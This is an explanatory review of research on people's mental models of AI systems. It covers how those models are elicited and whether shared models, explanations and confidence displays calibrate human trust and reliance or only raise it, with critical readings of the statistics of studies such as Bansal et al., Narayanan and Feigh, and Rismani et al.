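Researchers use the term elicitation for getting a mental model into a form that others can examine. They watch people work, interview them, give them questionnaires, or record their actions and eye movements. For human teams, they most often map concepts. In one such method, a person rates how closely each pair of terms is related, and a program called Pathfinder turns the ratings into a network of links. In an example by Cooke and colleagues, the pilot's and navigator's networks share two of nine links, or 22%. The probability of getting this value by chance is 30%, so it is little evidence that the two people think alike.

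All these methods can find only what the researcher thinks to look for. Questions may also change the mental model they are meant to measure. In the review's example, asking a person how trustworthy an AI is may make them more sceptical of it.

*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez et al., 2026) reviews 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. Some of these studies evaluate what people understand about a particular system, while others collect lay theories about a class of systems. The beliefs they examine may concern how a system behaves, how it works internally, what it resembles, or what human qualities people see in it. Researchers choose their methods based more on the kind of system and the customs of their research community than on theory. As a result, two studies of "mental models" may have measured quite different beliefs. For example, an analyst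 could explain how a detector processes an image without knowing which images it gets wrong.

A more direct way to measure calibration is to ask for predictions. The detector in the earlier example is right on 90% of clear images and 60% of cloudy ones. An analyst with an accurate model of it would predict about 11 correct answers on 12 clear images and 7 on 12 cloudy ones. If she predicted 9 for each, her total would be correct, but her expectations would have no resolution.

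In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used this method with 203 online workers. Each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI, and could earn a bonus for estimating the partner's score accurately. The researchers chose AI and human partners with similar accuracy on each topic. A third of the participants never learned the real scores. On average, this group rated AI partners 3.0 points above themselves and human partners 0.8 points above.

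The other participants saw the real scores after every set. Their estimates improved quickly over the first four to six sets and then changed little. After all 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people.

To find out what lay behind these estimates, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, which test designers use to infer how able students are and how hard the questions are. A person's score *x* on a set depends on the difference between their ability *a* and the set's difficulty *d*:

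x = f(a − d)

Here *f* turns this difference into a score, with some random variation. If *x* is instead the score a participant *expects* a partner to get, the same equation gives the partner's perceived ability and the perceived difficulty of the questions for that partner. Kelly and colleagues compared a version that gives each partner a single ability with one that gives each partner a separate ability for each topic.

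The version with separate abilities predicted participants' later estimates better, so people did recognise that an AI has strengths and weaknesses. But they expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together much more than a person's, although the actual scores of AI and human partners varied across topics in nearly the same way. Their estimates for each topic were still too close to the AI's overall average in the last round (low resolution), although they had seen contrary evidence 15 times.

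Participants also seemed to estimate other people's ability by adjusting up or down from their own, but did this less for AIs. When they thought they had done badly on a set, they expected a human partner to have found it hard too, but their expectations of an AI hardly changed.

The AIs were language models available in January 2023, and current models answer far more trivia correctly, so people today might overrate an AI by less, or even underrate it. Researchers can use the same method to find out if they know the right answers and can collect enough predictions.

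### Finding mismatches in conversation

Stopping people to ask for predictions interrupts their work, so some researchers look for mismatched models in what team members say. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, distinguish four kinds of discrepancy:

- In a belief contradiction, one member believes something and another believes the opposite. For example, a team leader thinks a wing of a building will collapse in 30 minutes, and the safety officer thinks it will stand for two hours.
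- In an omission, one member's model lacks something that another knows, such as the need for protective gear near a chemical spill.
- A false belief conflicts with the established facts.
- An unsupported belief has nothing to confirm or contradict it, such as a searcher's report of tapping sounds that nobody else heard.

Twenty pairs of people played a video game in which they looked for targets from a tower. One partner in each pair had written descriptions of the targets but could not see far. The other had powerful binoculars and a camera but no descriptions, so they had to talk. A language model tagged 1,447 discrepancies in their transcribed speech over four eight-minute levels, most of them omissions. The number per pair ranged from 44 to 176.

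The average number of discrepancies in a pair's first three levels correlated with the number in the fourth (r = 0.56). Kowalyshyn and Scheutz warn that this may only mean that some pairs consistently have more discrepancies than others. Their evidence that discrepancies harm performance comes from comparing two pairs, which is far too few to show a relationship. One pair scored 8 out of 19 on finding targets, and the other, which had more discrepancies, scored 5.

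The method also has trouble detecting the error that Team 1 made on the quiz. If both members of a pair believe that lost hikers are to the north when the hikers are actually to the south, their conversation contains no contradiction or omission. Only someone who knows where the hikers are can identify the false belief.

All the pairs were human. A researcher could also tag the transcript of a conversation between a person and a language model, but the tags for the model's side would describe what it wrote. The researcher would still have to check whether its actions matched.

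## Whether shared models calibrate trust or only raise it

Many researchers expect shared mental models to help human-machine teams as they seem to help human ones. Walsh and Feigh (2023), in *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams*, start from the hypothesis that such models make these teams more effective and reduce the dissonance between people and AI systems. Calibrated trust is a more specific benefit, and the argument that sharing produces it needs four premises:

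1. A shared mental model lets team members predict each other.
2. Those predictions include when the machine will fail.
3. People set their trust by those predictions.
4. Their reliance follows their trust.

If all four hold, an analyst who comes to share expectations with her image detector will follow it more on open desert and less where there are long shadows. If the second fails, she may just trust it more on every image. If the third fails, her trust depends on something else, such as how human the detector seems. If the fourth fails, her trust may become well calibrated without changing her decisions.

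Even if every premise is roughly true, the overall effect may be small. In a simple chain where each step affects only the next, the correlations multiply. If four steps each had a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between sharing a model and relying on the machine would be about 0.06.

### Predicting a machine teammate

The argument for the first premise is that people can plan around a teammate if they know how it chooses its next move. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of giving people this knowledge. Sixty people from a university, most of them experienced video-game players, played a surveillance game in which each flew one aircraft and a rule-based agent flew another. The pair had four minutes to identify targets on a map, and they could identify a hostile target's weapon only by flying close enough for it to hit them. Twenty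 participants first read a six-page description of the agent's rules, strengths and weaknesses, another twenty had a practice round with the agent, and the last twenty had neither. Everyone then played four rounds.

Both familiarised groups were more likely to send the agent after weapons (p = 0.021), which was sensible because the agent's aircraft could take more damage. The unfamiliarised group moved towards the same plan in later rounds, so familiarisation mainly saved the other two groups some trial and error. In interviews, 23 participants said that understanding how the agent made decisions helped them anticipate its behaviour.

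Their actual predictions were not very good. In a three-question quiz about what the agent would do, those who had read the description averaged 1.85 right answers, those who had practised 1.84, and the rest 1.50, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). Each question seems to have had two possible answers, so guessing would also average 1.5. The agent's rule was to favour a quarter of the map if it had at least seven more targets than the next-densest quarter. When one question described a lead of six, only 45% of those who had read the description answered correctly. Most participants found the formulas behind the agent's priorities too complex to use during play.

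Average game scores were also close, at 1,287 for the readers, 1,295 for those who had practised and 1,275 for the rest. Many readers gave the agent all the dangerous work. This protected their own aircraft, but the agent could not identify every weapon in time by itself, so they lost the chance of a bonus for finishing early. It seems that people can divide work sensibly with a machine without being able to predict what it will do in a particular case, and that a good description of the machine can make them stick to the first plan the description suggests.

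The main objection to the premise is that a shared model may not develop at all. *Let’s Think Together!* (Schelble and colleagues, 2022) compared all-human teams of three with three-member teams that included one or two AI teammates. The teams allocated scarce emergency resources in the NeoCITIES simulation. Communication helped both kinds of team develop a common understanding, and the human-AI teams benefited particularly from discussing actions and explicitly stating shared goals. But mental models in the human-AI teams were not consistently similar.

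*I See You*, another experiment with NeoCITIES, found that teams with AI members outperformed all-human teams, and that teams with more than one AI member did best. In the teams with AI members, mental models tended to be more similar when spatial awareness was high. All-human teams showed the opposite trend, although the separate effects were inconclusive. A machine teammate can evidently improve a team's results without reliably making its members' mental models more similar.

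### Predicting its failures

To calibrate her trust, a person has to predict whether the machine will be right, as well as what it will do. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe this in terms of the AI's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. They write the boundary and the person's mental model of it as two functions:

f(x, h(x)) → {T, F}

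m(x′) → {T, F}

Here x is a case and h(x) is the AI's answer to it. The function f gives T if that answer is right and F if it is wrong. The function m gives the person's prediction of whether the answer is right, based on x′, the features of the case she can see. She accepts a wrong answer when m gives T and f gives F, and rejects a right one when m gives F and f gives T.

Bansal and colleagues tested how easily people learn different error boundaries. Online workers inspected objects on a simulated assembly line with the help of an AI called Marvin. For each object, they could accept Marvin's verdict or press a button that computed the right one. Accepting a right verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. If Marvin has a probability p of being right, a worker who accepts can expect 4p − 16(1 − p) cents, so accepting pays only when p is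 above 80%. The experimenters generated the defects at random so that workers could not learn to spot them and could earn a good score only by learning when Marvin failed.

In one version, Marvin was wrong whenever the object was a small circle. One worker lost money on a small red circle and learned to override Marvin on those. She then accepted wrong verdicts on small blue circles until she learned to override those too, and later made another mistake on a red one. After that, she worked out that colour made no difference and made the best choice every time.

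Some boundaries were harder to learn. With 25 workers in each condition, scores fell when Marvin failed on two combinations of features, such as red squares and small circles, instead of one. They also fell when the objects had more features to consider. Two AIs with the same accuracy can therefore produce different team results if one's failures are simpler to describe.

The experimenters also made the boundary less reliable. When Marvin failed on 85% or 70% of a certain kind of object and never on anything else, workers' choices still improved with practice. But when it failed on 85% of that kind and 15% of everything else, the share of workers who made the best choice stayed close to half.

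Bansal and colleagues report that fewer than half of the workers trusted Marvin in the 70% version, although it was right in more than half of the rounds. Some of this caution may have been sensible. Marvin was right on only 30% of the troublesome objects, far below the 80% needed to make accepting its answers worthwhile, so a worker with a perfect mental model would have overridden it on all of them, including those it got right.

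This is the best evidence for the second premise, and it goes somewhat further, because workers learned to accept Marvin's right verdicts and override its wrong ones. But the game made learning easier by showing them the result of every choice immediately, whereas an analyst may wait weeks to find out whether a target was real, or never find out. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the worst-performing quarter of workers to remove spam, which may have removed some honest people who never learned the boundary. They mention another of their experiments from 2019, in which updating an AI to a more accurate version could make the team perform worse, because the new version failed on cases where people had learned to trust the old one.

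People may also judge a machine's performance more coarsely than they need to. In another experiment that Walsh and Feigh summarise, untrained people rated how well an AI had chosen places for disaster supplies. Their ratings were accurate on average, but they tended to sort the AI's performance into separate levels rather than rate it on a continuous scale. Walsh and Feigh call this a binary bias. They warn that people may classify systems as simply good or bad, then rely too much on the good ones and neglect the others. These people's trust would have very low resolution even if it was about right on average.

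*Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors. Few independent studies have therefore checked the results with Marvin, and they may not carry over to language models, whose failures are seldom as easy to describe as "small circles".

### What people base their trust on

Hanna and Richards (2018) provide the most direct support for the third premise. People who reported more shared understanding with a virtual agent also trusted it more. But the same people supplied both ratings, so someone who liked the agent could have rated it highly on both. The ratings also don't show whether the higher trust was better calibrated.

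Schelble and colleagues found that people in human-AI teams trusted their AI teammates less and perceived less "team cognition", or shared thinking, in their teams. This also fits the premise, since both measures were lower. But it leaves open whether trust was calibrated, because lower trust is an improvement only if the AI teammates were less reliable than people would otherwise have assumed.

People do respond to how they see a machine perform, at least when it performs badly. Narayanan and Feigh (2025), in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, describe a 2019 experiment by Yin, Vaughan and Wallach in which the experimenters told people how accurate a model was. The stated accuracy affected people's trust even after they had seen the model perform well, but it had at most a very small effect once they had seen it perform badly.

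But trust may also depend on other things. In *Enhancing Decision-Making in Human-Machine Teams*, Nijjar, Promnorakid and colleagues report preliminary results from two experiments, each with 20 participants, who distributed limited resources among cities in a pandemic. They played first alone and then with AI teammates. One AI tended to commit the largest amount on offer, and its stated confidence was higher when its choices were better. A second, "humanised" AI imitated the choices and confidence of people from the first experiment.

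In the second experiment, participants' median trust was 75% for the humanised AI and 65% for the other AI (p < 0.05), but teams made better decisions with the less trusted AI. Its unfamiliar strategy gradually led participants to adopt a better strategy of their own. With the humanised AI, they kept to their weaker initial strategy of matching resources to the severity of each outbreak. Nijjar and colleagues suggest that the AI's human-like behaviour may have reinforced this habit.

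The experiment did not measure shared mental models, so it shows only that a machine that behaves like its user can gain trust without improving the team's work. Participants also could not accept or reject the AI's advice. In teams of two, the computer adopted the more confident member's choice, which worked badly with the humanised AI because neither its confidence nor the person's was a good guide to who was right.

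Alternatively, participants may have trusted the humanised AI more because they found it more predictable. It improved steadily, whereas the other AI did well with few cities and worse with many. This interpretation is more favourable to the premise because participants would have based their trust on their predictions, although they would have been predicting what the AI would do rather than how well it would do it.

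### Accepting more advice without choosing better

In the drone experiment mentioned earlier, compliance rose and no longer correlated with trust, and Narayanan and Feigh's own experiment found a similar separation between the two. These results cast doubt on the fourth premise, although it seems natural because people generally use what they trust. Narayanan and Feigh's experiment also comes closest of these studies to testing whether a mental model of a machine calibrates reliance or only raises it.

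Eighty online participants each managed a disaster-relief team in a storm-struck city. On each of 12 tasks, they placed a supply of food and a generator on a map. One AI agent suggested where to put the food, and another suggested where to put the generator. Because both placements depended on flooding and no-go areas, the agents also combined that information into a single map for the participant. Each agent was right half the time, and participants saw their score after every task.

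The experiment had a 2×2 design with 20 people in each group. In half the teams, the agents processed the information the same way, so they always gave the manager identical maps, which were wrong on six tasks. In the other half, they processed it differently, so their maps conflicted and the errors alternated between them. The experimenters briefed half the managers in each condition on the agents' tendency to make errors and on how a mismatch between agents affected the maps. The other managers received no briefing.

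The table below compares briefed and unbriefed managers. The χ² values come from a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares ranks. A larger value makes chance a less likely explanation for the difference but does not measure its size.

| Measure | Agents' maps agreed | Agents' maps conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| Decision quality | No clear difference (χ² = 0.04, p = 0.84) | Worse (χ² = 9.28, p < 0.01) |
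| Clicks to check information | Fewer (χ² = 31.03, p < 0.001) | Fewer (χ² = 8.28, p < 0.01) |
| Time per decision | Shorter (χ² = 50.25, p < 0.001) | Shorter (χ² = 31.86, p < 0.001) |
| Agreement with the agents | Higher (χ² = 15.43, p < 0.001) | Higher (χ² = 6.40, p < 0.05) |

Briefed managers followed the agents more, checked less and worked faster. When the maps conflicted, these managers also made worse decisions on average than those who knew nothing about the agents. Narayanan and Feigh attribute this partly to the briefed managers' "illusion of understanding" and partly to the greater vigilance of the others, who noticed the conflict and investigated it.

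They also calculated how appropriate the agreement was, by counting how often managers accepted a suggestion that was right or rejected one that was wrong. The briefing made no difference to this score. They do not report acceptance separately for right and wrong suggestions, but one can work out roughly what happened. Let a be the proportion of right suggestions that a manager accepts, and b the proportion of wrong ones. Since half of the suggestions are right:

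agreement = (a + b) / 2

appropriateness = (a + 1 − b) / 2

Suppose half of the suggestions are right. If agreement rises and appropriateness stays the same, the acceptance rates for right and wrong suggestions must have risen by the same amount. For example, suppose unbriefed managers accept 60% of right suggestions and 40% of wrong ones, and briefed managers accept 75% and 55%. Agreement rises from 50% to 65%, but appropriateness stays at 60% because the briefed managers accept as many additional wrong suggestions as right ones.

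This calculation is approximate because Narayanan and Feigh counted a manager as agreeing if she followed either agent's suggestion. With 20 people in a group, they could also have missed a modest improvement in appropriateness. But the calculation does not support their conclusion that briefed managers were "better equipped to identify when to follow" the agents. On these figures, the briefing increased reliance without calibrating it, perhaps because the agents erred in random order, so knowing why two maps conflicted did not tell a manager which one was wrong.

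Their abstract reports a more favourable result for improvement over time. When the maps conflicted, scores rose by about 1.03 points per task for briefed managers (p < 0.05) and about 0.57 for unbriefed managers (p = 0.14). Narayanan and Feigh infer that a mental model helps people to close the gap. However, the two rates differ by only 0.46 points, and each has an uncertainty of about 0.4, so the experiment provides little evidence that briefed managers learned faster. Even if they did, they were partly making up for a worse start.

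The briefing also had little effect on what managers thought of the agents. They rated each one from 0 to 5 on seven scales, including competence, confidence and willingness to work with it again. The only reported difference was that, when the maps conflicted, unbriefed managers thought the food agent caused trouble more often (χ² = 4.36, p < 0.05). The two agents were equally accurate, so Narayanan and Feigh conclude that briefed managers judged the agents' relative competence better. But seven ratings of two agents in two conditions allow 28 comparisons, and chance alone would make one or two of them significant at this level.

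If these ratings measure trust fairly well, the briefing raised reliance without raising trust, and the fourth premise is wrong about how the briefing worked. Managers may have accepted more suggestions because the briefing made conflicting maps seem normal, or because checking felt less necessary. Briefed managers did report less mental demand and effort when the maps conflicted. That reduction could justify a small loss of quality for a manager with hundreds of routine decisions to make, but it probably doesn't in disaster relief.

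Narayanan and Feigh recommend testing their results with experts, more than 12 tasks and more serious consequences. They also point out that unbriefed managers could make up for what they didn't know by studying the maps. An accurate model of the agents might matter more when people have no such information.

Other ways of informing people may not increase reliance. Parakh, Bowers and Feigh observe in *Using Mental Models to Understand the Effect of AI Transparency on Trust* that transparency has sometimes led to under-reliance and sometimes to over-reliance. They propose a game-based experiment with an AI that displays its confidence, to test whether people's mental models explain the difference.

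### Effects on team performance

Walsh (2023), in *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, obtained a more encouraging result with a similar task. Each of 117 participants completed 12 tasks, placing disaster supplies on a map while a program recommended an area. The program was a simple maximisation algorithm, which she notes would not traditionally count as intelligent. She used the instructions to give participants different beliefs, then checked with a quiz that they had absorbed them.

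Some participants falsely believed that purple squares on the map were worth 50 points, when choosing one lost them 25. Some of these people knew that the program could be wrong and that it valued purple squares differently, but not whether they or the program had the right value. The others believed that the program had the same information as they did and was always accurate. Walsh also varied the program's information about people. One version took into account that they could not place supplies on hazardous red squares, and the other recommended areas as if they could.

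Participants who were right about both the task and the program outscored those who were wrong only about purple squares by 12.8 points out of 100, and those who were wrong about both by 22.2. Among people who misunderstood the task, an accurate picture of the program thus raised scores by about nine points and allowed them to close much of the gap with practice. A plausible reason is that knowing the program has different information about purple squares gives someone grounds to question her own belief, which she lacks if she thinks it shares all her information.

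The size of this benefit depends on the comparison group. Walsh gave participants in hers a false model of the program by telling them that it never made mistakes. Narayanan and Feigh's unbriefed managers were not told this and became more careful. The two experiments are therefore compatible. Replacing a false belief in a machine's accuracy with a true account of its limits may help people a good deal, while an account that only explains its behaviour may make them less watchful than no account at all.

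Giving the program a model of its users, by contrast, had a clearer effect on effort than on scores. Scores rose by about 5.3 points, but with a standard error of 3.8 this could be chance. People using the version that didn't account for their limits took about 8.3 seconds longer per task and made 5.2 more clicks. According to Walsh and Feigh's preliminary analysis, people who understood the program could make up for its lack of a user model, but only with extra time and effort. Users can benefit from such a model without any change in trust, because a program that stops recommending impossible locations gives better advice.

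Research on human teams has linked better shared mental models to better performance, but *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* calls it unclear how such models may differ when some members are AI agents. Of the studies described here, Walsh's gives the strongest evidence that mental models affect the performance of human-machine teams, because she assigned the models herself and found a clear difference in scores. But she linked performance to the accuracy of people's beliefs about the program, so her result does not show that agreement between person and machine would have the same effect. Narayanan and Feigh, who also assigned mental models, found no benefit in one condition and a loss in the other. There is thus some experimental support for a link between mental models and performance, but the link does not hold generally, and neither experiment connects it to calibrated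 trust.

Researchers can't fill this gap just by showing that teams with better-calibrated reliance get better results. If they define calibration as following the machine when it performs well, and the task is mostly deciding whether to follow it, calibration and results will rise together almost by definition. They would still have to show that a shared model improved calibration.

A convincing test would compare the person's model with the machine's representation or behaviour and with the facts, and report separately how often she accepts right and wrong advice. The table shows how much of this each study does.

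| Study | Objective measure of sharing | Measure of model accuracy | Reliance split by right and wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Richards | No, self-rated | No | No |
| Schelble and colleagues | Yes, similarity of team members' models | No, similarity instead | No, members shared out the work |
| Bansal and colleagues | No | Indirect, from how close workers' choices came to the best ones | Yes |
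| Walsh | No, assigned through instructions | Yes, a quiz after the instructions | No |
| Narayanan and Feigh | No, assigned through a briefing | No, the quiz came before the briefing and covered only the task | No, one combined score |
| Bowers and colleagues | No | Yes, a three-question quiz | No |
| Nijjar and colleagues | No | No | No, the computer combined the choices |

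## When knowing more about the system fails to calibrate trust

Narayanan and Feigh briefed some managers about their AI agents. These managers knew more than the others, yet they probably accepted more wrong suggestions as well as more right ones. The kind of knowledge they gained may explain this. An analyst can know how her image detector works (for instance, that engineers trained it on labelled images), what it does (it labels every image before she decides), or where it errs, which is what the workers who practised with Marvin learned.

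Only knowledge of a system's errors directly helps an operator decide when to overrule it. Other knowledge about the system helps if she can infer the errors from it. For example, if she learns that the engineers used only images taken around noon, she might expect the system to have trouble with long shadows before she sees it make a mistake. But many descriptions of how a system works leave out the facts she would need to infer its errors.

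In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) distinguish a functional mental model, which is an understanding of how to use a system, from a structural one, which adds an understanding of how the system works. They had reasons to expect structural models to help. In a 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues, people who learned how a music recommender worked formed more accurate models of it and were more satisfied with its recommendations. Drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control also override its unsafe behaviour better than drivers who know only the controls.

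### The writing-assistant experiment

Rismani and colleagues recruited 48 people who had written cover letters before but knew little about AI writing assistants. Each had 15 minutes, or 20 on request, to write a letter of about 300 words for a customer-service job at a fictional company. When they pressed a key, the assistant used GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to offer up to five continuations of their text. They could also type instructions to steer the suggestions.

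Half of the participants (the functional group) first watched a four-minute video about using the assistant. The other half (the structural group) watched a nine-minute video that covered the same material and also explained how the language model generates suggestions, how the program filters them, and how the user's text and instructions change them. On a seven-question quiz, the structural group averaged 6.1 correct answers and the functional group 5.2 (p = 0.002). The gap was largest on the question of whether the program filters the model's suggestions before displaying them, which 79% of the structural group and 21% of the functional group answered correctly.

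The researchers had the model rewrite two of every five suggestions to include one spelling or grammar mistake each, so someone picking at random would choose a flawed suggestion 40% of the time. The structural video's outline has no item on where suggestions go wrong.

| Measure | Functional group | Structural group | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted per request | 65% | 69% | 0.25* |
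| Accepted suggestions that contained a planted error | 14.6% | 22.6% | 0.084 |
| Flawed suggestions accepted per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.015 |
| Rating of ease of use (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 4.38 | 0.022* |
| Agreement that the suggestions were error-free (1 to 5) | 1.71 | 2.13 | 0.072* |

*One-sided test.

The structural group's finished letters also needed more corrections per word, according to the grammar checker Grammarly, with the group averages about two-thirds of a standard deviation apart (d = 0.67). The letters were about equally good in relevance, flow and tone, and the groups did not differ clearly in how much they edited suggestions or how much control they felt.

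Both groups avoided most of the planted errors, and everyone noticed that the suggestions contained some. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the longer explanation made the assistant seem more competent, so people relied on it too much. Learning that the program filters its suggestions may also have led people to assume it had already removed the bad ones. They also suggest that the structural group may have paid more attention to the content of suggestions than to their grammar.

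A sample of 48 is too small to distinguish between these explanations, and the difference itself is open to doubt. Rismani and colleagues had predicted the opposite result. In their pilot study with eight people, 22% of the suggestions that the functional group accepted contained errors, against 11% for the structural group. They report a one-sided test for the corrections, which is inappropriate when the difference is opposite to the prediction. A two-sided test on their figures gives p ≈ 0.025, so the difference remains statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval extends from about 0.1 to 1.25 standard deviations, or from almost no effect to a very large one.

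The difference in native language between the groups is a more serious problem. Sixteen of the 24 people in the functional group were native English speakers, compared with only ten in the structural group. When the researchers adjusted for this, the difference in flawed suggestions per word was no longer significant (p = 0.073). They report no such adjustment for corrections in the finished letters. Since participants wrote about 60% of the text themselves, a group with more second-language writers might have needed more corrections whichever video it watched.

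The difference in ease of use is also not significant at the stricter 0.01 threshold that the researchers set because they compared five ratings. The experiment is weak evidence that structural knowledge does harm, and somewhat better evidence that it doesn't reliably help people catch errors.

### How explanations raise acceptance

Many systems also explain each answer, for example by listing the features that mattered most or giving a paragraph of reasons. People may not read these explanations closely enough to notice flaws that could reveal a bad answer, and may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is trustworthy. A fluent explanation can also strengthen the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand a mechanism better than they do.

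Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that a language model's explanation gives reasons why its answer is supposed to be correct, which are not necessarily how the model arrived at it. A model can also produce such reasons for a wrong answer. In their preregistered experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model. Explanations made them rely more on both its right and its wrong answers.

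Earlier studies of other AI systems found much the same. In the 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues that included law-school admission questions, explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong. Also in 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied people who predicted apartment prices with a model's help. Fok and Weld report that, even with explanations of which features mattered, the person and model together did not outperform the better of the two alone.

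The length of an explanation can have a similar effect. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. To measure resolution, they calculated how often a person gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%, whereas the models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%. The internal confidence therefore contained information about likely errors that the explanations didn't convey.

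In a second experiment, the explanations ranged from bare statements of about nine words to a longest set with a median of 115 words. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, and the statistical evidence favours no difference. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to judge the explanations' content, so length may affect experts less.

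Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested a related kind of disclosure in a preregistered experiment. Their 240 participants judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined two assessments, one based on the car's photos and the other on its specifications. Some participants also saw the separate assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Participants nevertheless followed the advice more when they could see that the assessments agreed, while seeing them disagree made no difference.

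When people saw the separate assessments and an explanation, they followed 77.4% of right advice, up from 67.8%, but overrode only 35.4% of wrong advice, down from 43.8%. Acceptance rose by 9.6 points for right advice and 8.4 for wrong advice. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, this added about five appropriate choices per hundred (0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4 ≈ 5.1). With an AI that was right only 40% of the time, the same shift would have reduced them by about one per hundred. Accuracy can therefore improve almost entirely because people accept more advice. Participants' use of agreement was still understandable, since agreement between two sources often carries information outside such an experiment.

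### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person check whether the machine's answer is correct. On this view, it hardly matters to the decision-maker whether the explanation faithfully describes the machine's reasoning, although an engineer looking for faults may need to know.

Their main example is a maze. An AI says whether there is a way through and draws a path. Without the path, a person would have to solve the maze herself or trust the AI, but she can check a drawn path by tracing it to see whether it crosses a wall. Suppose there are 100 mazes, all with a way through, and she needs two minutes to solve one but ten seconds to trace a path. If the AI draws a valid path in 70 of them, she can trace all 100 paths and solve the remaining 30 mazes in about 77 minutes, instead of the 200 she would need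 alone. This works even if she is more accurate than the AI, because she accepts only the paths she has checked.

Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick. The check has limits. In a maze, a path that runs through a wall is certainly wrong, but there may still be another way out. If the AI says there is no way out, it has no path for a person to check.

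Knowing the reasons behind a medical risk score may not help a doctor judge how far to trust it. Suppose a program gives a patient an 80% risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within a day, and lists a fast heart rate and low blood pressure as the main reasons. The doctor can check both readings, but she can't determine from them whether the risk is 80% or 40%. Seeing whether the patient develops sepsis won't settle it either, because even if the score is perfectly calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with that score will not. The hospital can compare scores with outcomes for hundreds of past patients, which would show how reliable the program is in general but not whether it is right about this patient. The list of reasons can still help occasionally, for instance if the doctor knows that the low blood pressure reading came from a loose cuff.

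Fok and Weld tested the thesis against published research on 29 decision tasks. In all five tasks where they judged that explanations allowed verification, the team outperformed both the person and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, including one on sepsis treatment, it did not. In the remaining three, the team outperformed both, but it also did so without an explanation, when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The pattern fits the thesis closely, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, which makes it easier to find a fit.

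Kim and colleagues' experiment provides newer support. Clickable sources, which let people check an answer, reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones, though explanations increased reliance on right answers more. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so, which is a small basis for a general conclusion.

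The writing assistant is a harder case for the thesis. People fluent in English can check grammar without any explanation, yet some still accepted flawed suggestions. To catch the flaws, people must also think checking is worth the trouble. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting.

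Explanations may help in ways other than verification. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites evidence that people delegate better when explanations show how the model's reasoning differs from their own. Such a difference doesn't show who is right, but a person can use it to decide which cases to re-examine.

### Confidence, self-assessment and thinking first

*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes remedies that lead people to weigh the evidence themselves from remedies that help them understand how reliable the system is. Displayed confidence belongs with the efforts to convey reliability, and costs users little effort. Steyvers and colleagues examined what would happen if a model said it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" according to its internal confidence. They measured calibration with the expected calibration error:

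ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

N is the total number of estimates, and each Bₘ is a group of similar estimates, such as those between 80% and 90%. The formula averages the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence reduced people's calibration error and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers simulated this by selecting the estimates from their second experiment in which the wording happened to match. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions, which suggests that knowing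 which answers to doubt is of little use to people who lack a better one.

The model's stated confidence must also be accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time, and that their overconfidence grew as questions became harder. A display of these confidence levels would mislead people most on hard questions, where they most need a warning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. Developers can reduce this bias by presenting the answer as the user's before asking the model to rate it.

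Showing people a model's alternative answers gives them some idea of its uncertainty, but it may not help when the model is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and this smaller gain could be due to chance.

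A machine can also assess its own competence and signal when it needs help. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) trained a second neural network to predict whether an image classifier's label was correct. People worked with this classifier and with one whose self-assessment was based on the probability it assigned to its label, which is often a poor guide to accuracy. Both classifiers were right on 80% of images. For each of 50 images, the classifier indicated whether it needed assistance, and the person had five seconds to decide whether to take over.

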